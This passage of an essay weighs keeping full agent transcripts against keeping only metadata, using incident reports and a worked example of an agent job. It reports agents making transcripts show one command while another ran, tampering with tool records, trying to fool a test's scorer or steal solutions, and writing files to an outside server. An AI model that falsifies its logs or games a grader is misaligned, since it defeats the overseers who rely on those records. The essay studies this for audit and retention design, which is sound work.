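About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false tool call, where the agent made the transcript show one command while another ran. METR found only small tests of this kind, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered output METR found in the transcripts it reviewed, unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

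If an agent can replace a command after the runtime has issued it, the runtime's log will describe the wrong command, whether it stores the command's content or only metadata. An investigator would have to compare the log with a record from the system that received the command.

### Keeping transcripts or only metadata

People who want companies to keep full transcripts can point to the conflicting accounts of the agents' motives. Hugging Face inferred from the logs it had recovered that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for answers. METR read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents already believed their tasks were impossible and hoped to fool the scorer.

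The difference affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents are trying to deceive a scorer, hiding the solutions more carefully would do little, but removing impossible tasks might help. Tool names and timestamps alone could not have shown whether the agents were trying to deceive a scorer.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. After the most serious ones, it wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, as well as read transcripts.

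Transcripts can also help the victims of human attackers. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how investigators recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attackers' prompts, because the agents had stored them on the machine they ran on. But an intruder who got into Ana's laptop before someone wiped it would have found her locally stored prompts and password just as easily.

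The main argument for keeping only metadata is that a company can't leak, or be forced to hand over, text it never stored. Data-protection law also favours this approach. Nian and colleagues concede that detailed audit records can conflict with the duty to minimise personal data. They list redaction, restricted access and cryptographic commitments as possible remedies, but haven't shown which would preserve enough evidence for an audit.

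Keeping transcripts also doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see them. OpenAI gave METR unredacted transcripts but, citing intellectual property, allowed it to publish only thirty verbatim extracts of the models' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had more than a hundred such extracts.

The two positions tend to concern different agents, so they conflict less than they seem to. A laboratory has good reason to keep full transcripts of its own test runs, because they contain few customers' secrets and nobody can predict what the agents will do. The transcript of Ana's job contains a customer's address and a live password, and any questions about the job are likely to be ordinary ones about permissions and data. A company that does both kinds of work needs a separate rule for each.

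### Content for weeks, metadata for longer

For work like Ana's, a reasonable compromise is to keep restricted, encrypted copies of the content for a short time and the metadata for much longer. Choosing how long to keep the content is difficult, because it has to be available until someone knows they need it.

The Hugging Face dates allow a rough test of retention limits. If OpenAI had kept content for 30 days and suspended deletion on 20 July, when it made the connection, it would have saved everything since 20 June, including the whole intrusion. But according to its report, the first file that agents are known to have written to the package server dates from 20 April, 91 days before the connection, and their first message-board post from 12 May. The content from both days would have been deleted. A 90-day limit would have saved the content from 12 May, but the content from 20 April would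 have been deleted one day before the connection was made.

The Medicare breach is a harder test because, if nobody had suspended deletion before September, a 30-day limit would have deleted the content from June, and a 90-day limit might have deleted some of it.

Ana's company can lower this risk by using the metadata to decide what to keep longer. Run c-12 has three warning signs: a refusal followed by an approval, an email address in something sent outside the company, and a claim by the child that conflicts with the detector's result. A rule could automatically suspend deletion for such runs without anyone reading the content. But it would miss causes that looked ordinary at the time, such as the agents' first messages in May, which were small files they wrote to a server using a valid credential.

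The company also has to keep what the child's model had in its context when it wrote the ticket: the parent's instructions and the results of the earlier calls. The investigator needs this text to explain the ticket, and can't get that explanation from the encrypted copy of the database query. The text is the most sensitive material in the job, so it needs the strictest access rules and the earliest deletion date that the company can justify.

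If the company keeps that text for 30 days, the customer's complaint on 20 December arrives before it is deleted. The investigator can suspend deletion, get a second person's approval to decrypt the instructions, and see whether p-7 told c-12 to include the address. If the complaint arrives on 20 January, the investigator can still establish that c-12 sent an email address to the issue tracker, and under which delegation and by which rule, but not why it did so.
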